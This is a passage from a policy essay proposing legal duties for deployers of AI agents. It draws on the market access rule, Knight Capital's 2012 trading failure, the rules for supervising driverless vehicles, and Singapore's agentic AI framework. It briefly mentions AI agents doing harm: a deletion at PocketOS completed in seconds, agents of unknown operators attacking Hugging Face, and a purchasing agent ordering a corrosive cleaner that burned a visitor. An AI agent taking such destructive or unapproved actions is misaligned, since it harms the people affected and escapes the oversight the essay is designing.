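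The American market access rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) applies to brokers and dealers that can send orders directly to an exchange. It requires controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates. Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades. The firm must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

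The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It can hand some regulatory checks to a customer that is also a registered broker, but it remains responsible for them. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page from the brokerage industry's self-regulator, reports that some firms broke the exclusive-control requirement by letting an exchange set the financial limits on their orders. A deployer that accepted its vendor's default spending limit without asking whether it suited the business would make much the same mistake.

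### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares in 2012. That July it installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed the eighth, and Knight had no procedure for a second person to check. The missed server still held an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that signalled to this program when an order was complete, without retesting the program.

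On 1 August, the new software's settings activated the old program. While processing 212 customer orders, it sent millions of orders in 45 minutes and traded more than 397 million shares. Knight lost over $460 million.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes failures at several steps. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system emailed a group of staff 97 times about an error in the router. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Anyone who had understood the first email would have had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30.

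Once trading began, senior staff saw on their monitoring screen that a huge position was building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the screen didn't display the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The limit also wasn't connected to the system sending the orders. Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair this one while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which started the old program on those servers too.

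Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. SEC (2013) called the case the agency's first enforcement action under the market access rule. The SEC faulted Knight for having no procedure that made messages like the 97 emails part of its monitoring. It did not have to prove that Knight knew what the emails contained, so a firm can't escape a rule like this by leaving its messages unread.

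The Knight case is evidence against relying on liability alone. Knight bore the $460 million loss itself, so it already had a much stronger financial reason to be careful than the threat of a $12 million penalty. The market access rule did not prevent the failure either, although its first requirements had applied for over a year. The failure also shows the weakness of a duty only to watch. People at Knight were watching, but they needed either the authority to shut the system down or a limit that stopped the orders.

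### People who oversee driverless vehicles

Germany has allowed vehicles without drivers in approved areas since 2021, provided that a person called the technical supervisor is available. The supervisor does not have to watch each journey. The vehicle must detect when it can't continue by itself, alert the supervisor and suggest a manoeuvre, which the supervisor allows or refuses. If the vehicle signals that its driving system needs to be switched off, the supervisor must switch it off without undue delay. If the vehicle loses its radio connection, it must bring itself to a safe stop.

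The German statute sets no response time in seconds and no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor. It requires the vehicle's keeper, usually the owner, to store data about events such as accidents, near misses and the supervisor's interventions. The keeper is also strictly liable for most injuries the vehicle causes, so German law combines liability with a duty to respond.

Since July 2026, California has required companies that run driverless cars to answer calls from police and other emergency officials within 30 seconds. When officials declare an area closed because of an emergency, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. Both duties begin with a warning from outside the company, so they apply whether or not the company noticed the problem itself.

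A phone number to call would help people harmed by an AI agent, but an agent often doesn't carry its operator's name the way a car does. Hugging Face could not have called OpenAI's staff during the July attack because it did not know whose agents were responsible. A duty for deployers to answer outsiders would work only if their agents also had to identify them.

### Guidance for deployers of agents

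Singapore's framework for AI agents is the most detailed government guidance for organisations that deploy them. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) announced it in January 2026 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and a second version followed in May after more than 60 companies commented. The framework is not legally binding, as JD Supra's *Singapore's New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026)* notes, though courts may take such guidance into account.

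IMDA recommends human approval before actions that are high-stakes or irreversible, such as payments and permanent deletions, and before unusual ones, such as opening a database unrelated to the agent's task. Requests for approval should be short and state the risk. For everything else, software should raise alerts, and the organisation should decide in advance what each kind of alert requires. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one might pause the agent until someone has reviewed it. If no supervisor can be reached, the system should refuse the action.

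The framework also includes companies' accounts of their own practice. Dayos, which sells business automation, sorts requests to its internal IT desk by how bad a mistake would be, whether it could be undone, and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agent handles about 60 per cent of requests alone, including password resets, and a reviewer examines a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10 per cent, such as security changes.

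Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources caps the total transfer at base salaries plus a margin. The cap works without anyone watching the run, and recalculating it each month keeps it close to what the agent should spend.

Data-protection authorities have also begun to publish commentary on agents. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* mentions the French, British and Spanish regulators. This commentary is not law, but the regulators enforce privacy statutes that bind deployers, including when a deployer reads its agent's logs.

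### Three designs for a duty

Lawmakers could combine these precedents into at least three duties for deployers of AI agents. The times below are suggestions.

| | Logs only | Alerts and a duty to respond | Live supervision of high-stakes actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent starts work | An action breaks a preset rule or looks unusual | The agent proposes something irreversible or above a set limit |
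| Who must act | Whoever sets up the agent | A named employee who can stop the agent, or a deputy | A trained person who can refuse and does not answer to whoever set the task |
| How fast | Recording starts with the first action | Software alerts within seconds and holds the action if it can; a person decides within 30 minutes if the matter is serious, or the next working day | Before the action takes effect |
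| Proof of compliance | A complete log, protected from alteration, for the required period | Times of alerts and responses, reasons for dismissing them, results of drills | Approvals and refusals, training records, results of tests with planted mistakes |

A duty to keep logs costs the least and is the easiest to check. An inspector could ask for the record of one order and see whether the firm could produce it. The duty would help people prove their claims, but it would prevent harm only if deployers took more care because claims could be proved. To work well for agents, the AI Act's log rule would have to specify what the log contains and cover logs that a vendor holds.

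A duty to respond to alerts resembles both the German vehicle rules and the European trading rule, except that the trading rule also requires people to watch the trading. Such a duty suits agents that take many actions, few of them dangerous. Its weakness is that a deployer could comply by setting an alert threshold that almost nothing crosses. The law could require deployers to record why they chose each threshold and to reconsider it after any mistake that didn't trigger an alert.

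For most deployers, live supervision should mean approving particular actions in advance rather than watching an agent work. If the PocketOS deletion had required an employee's approval, the employee could have had ten minutes to consider it instead of nine seconds. Live supervision is the most expensive design per action, so it makes sense only if the list of high-stakes actions is short.

### When a person is present but cannot help

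All this assumes that the person who gets the alert or request can do something useful with it. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a commentary in the online Harvard JOLT Digest, Htin argues that a person's mere presence should not count as reasonable care. People trust automated systems too much, and they lose concentration when a system rarely fails. Htin uses the term "warm body" role for a post whose holder has no real influence.

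In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, but prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and the driver later pleaded guilty to a lesser charge. Htin sees this as an example of a "liability sponge", a person who absorbs the blame for a badly designed system. A purchasing clerk who gets 200 alerts a day and can't cancel an order could be blamed in the same way.

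Htin would treat a deployer as negligent if it put a person in charge of a high-risk system without designing the job around what people can do. The deployer might make the person think before seeing the system's answer, as when a judge must write down reasons before seeing a computer's risk score. The deployer should also show when the system's answer is uncertain and train staff on how the system fails. Developers would have to supply systems that people can oversee, and both developers and deployers would have to keep monitoring them and report failures.

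The purchasing firm could apply this by having an employee write down what the office needs before seeing what the agent chose. An employee who had just written "mild floor cleaner" would be more likely to notice that the agent had picked a corrosive one.

Much of the proposal is persuasive, but Htin is a little unfair to existing law. Article 26 of the AI Act requires the person overseeing a system to have competence and authority, not just to be present. Htin also writes that if a deployer skips cheap design steps and serious harm follows, the breach will be "mathematically evident". But under the Hand formula, omitting a cheap precaution is not negligent if the precaution would have changed nothing.

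Htin wants to turn care into steps that a court can verify, and recommends a list of 36 questions for designing the work that people and AI do together. Following any widely recognised standard would count as initial evidence of reasonable care. This gives deployers some certainty, but a more serious difficulty is that a firm can answer the 36 questions and file the answers without changing how anyone works.

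Knight Capital's compliance staff had assessed the firm under the market access rule and concluded that it passed. According to the SEC, they mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order router failed. Staff disagreed about whether some of the written procedures required them to evaluate a control or just note that it existed. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after traders accidentally used test data in the live market, and it responded with fixes aimed at that one mistake, including a new checklist item.

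According to the law firm Steptoe, European legislators recently dropped a proposal for a binding template for AI providers' monitoring plans, and the Commission will instead issue guidance with a template by September 2027. Providers must still have a monitoring plan. But flexible rules are harder on small deployers, who are the least able to work out what a vague duty requires.

Tests of performance are harder to fake than paperwork. Airport security systems insert false images of weapons among the X-rays of real bags and record whether screeners notice. A deployer could similarly plant faulty orders among those an employee reviews and use software to stop them from going out. If the employee caught 17 of 20, the firm would have evidence of how well its monitoring worked. IMDA's suggestion of tracking how often people reject an agent's actions takes less work, but unlike planted mistakes,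 it can't distinguish a careless reviewer from a good agent, since either could produce a low rejection rate.

### The purchasing agent and a payments agent

A duty to keep logs should require the purchasing firm to record the product, the price and the name of whoever approved the order, and to keep that record at least until the time limit for the visitor with the burned hand to sue has passed. The logs would show what the agent ordered, but keeping them would not have prevented the burn.

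Alerts with a duty to respond would suit this firm best. Software would check the agent's 500 or so daily orders and payments and hold any order for a hazardous or unfamiliar product. If it held one in a hundred, an employee would have about five to review each day. Orders held on Friday evening could wait until Monday, so the firm would need no night shift. The firm's current rule requiring approval for orders above $250 would not be enough, because a few bottles of corrosive fluid might cost only $60.

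A larger company might have an agent that pays suppliers by instant transfer. Suppose the agent makes 300 payments a day, nearly all of them under $20,000 and to accounts the company has paid before. A log would show where stolen money had gone and might help the bank trace it. But an instant transfer in euros normally arrives within ten seconds, so even a trading-style alert would leave almost no time to act.

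This company needs live supervision of its riskiest payments. It could require someone other than the person who runs the agent to approve any payment that is above $100,000 or goes to a new account. If eight payments a day needed approval and each took ten minutes, the approver would spend 80 minutes a day on them. A drill could include a planted invoice with a supplier's name and a stranger's account number.

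Requiring approval for individual large payments would not prevent a failure like Knight's, in which a program repeated modest orders very fast. Suppose the agent started sending the same supplier $50,000 every second. No payment would reach the $100,000 threshold, and if an employee took half an hour to respond to the alert, $90 million would be gone. A ceiling of $2 million an hour would stop the agent after 40 payments. The American trading rule requires limits on the firm's total exposure as well as on single orders for much the same reason.

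A business with one employee can't provide an independent approver, but it could still set the hourly ceiling and ask its bank to hold any large payment to a new account until the next day.
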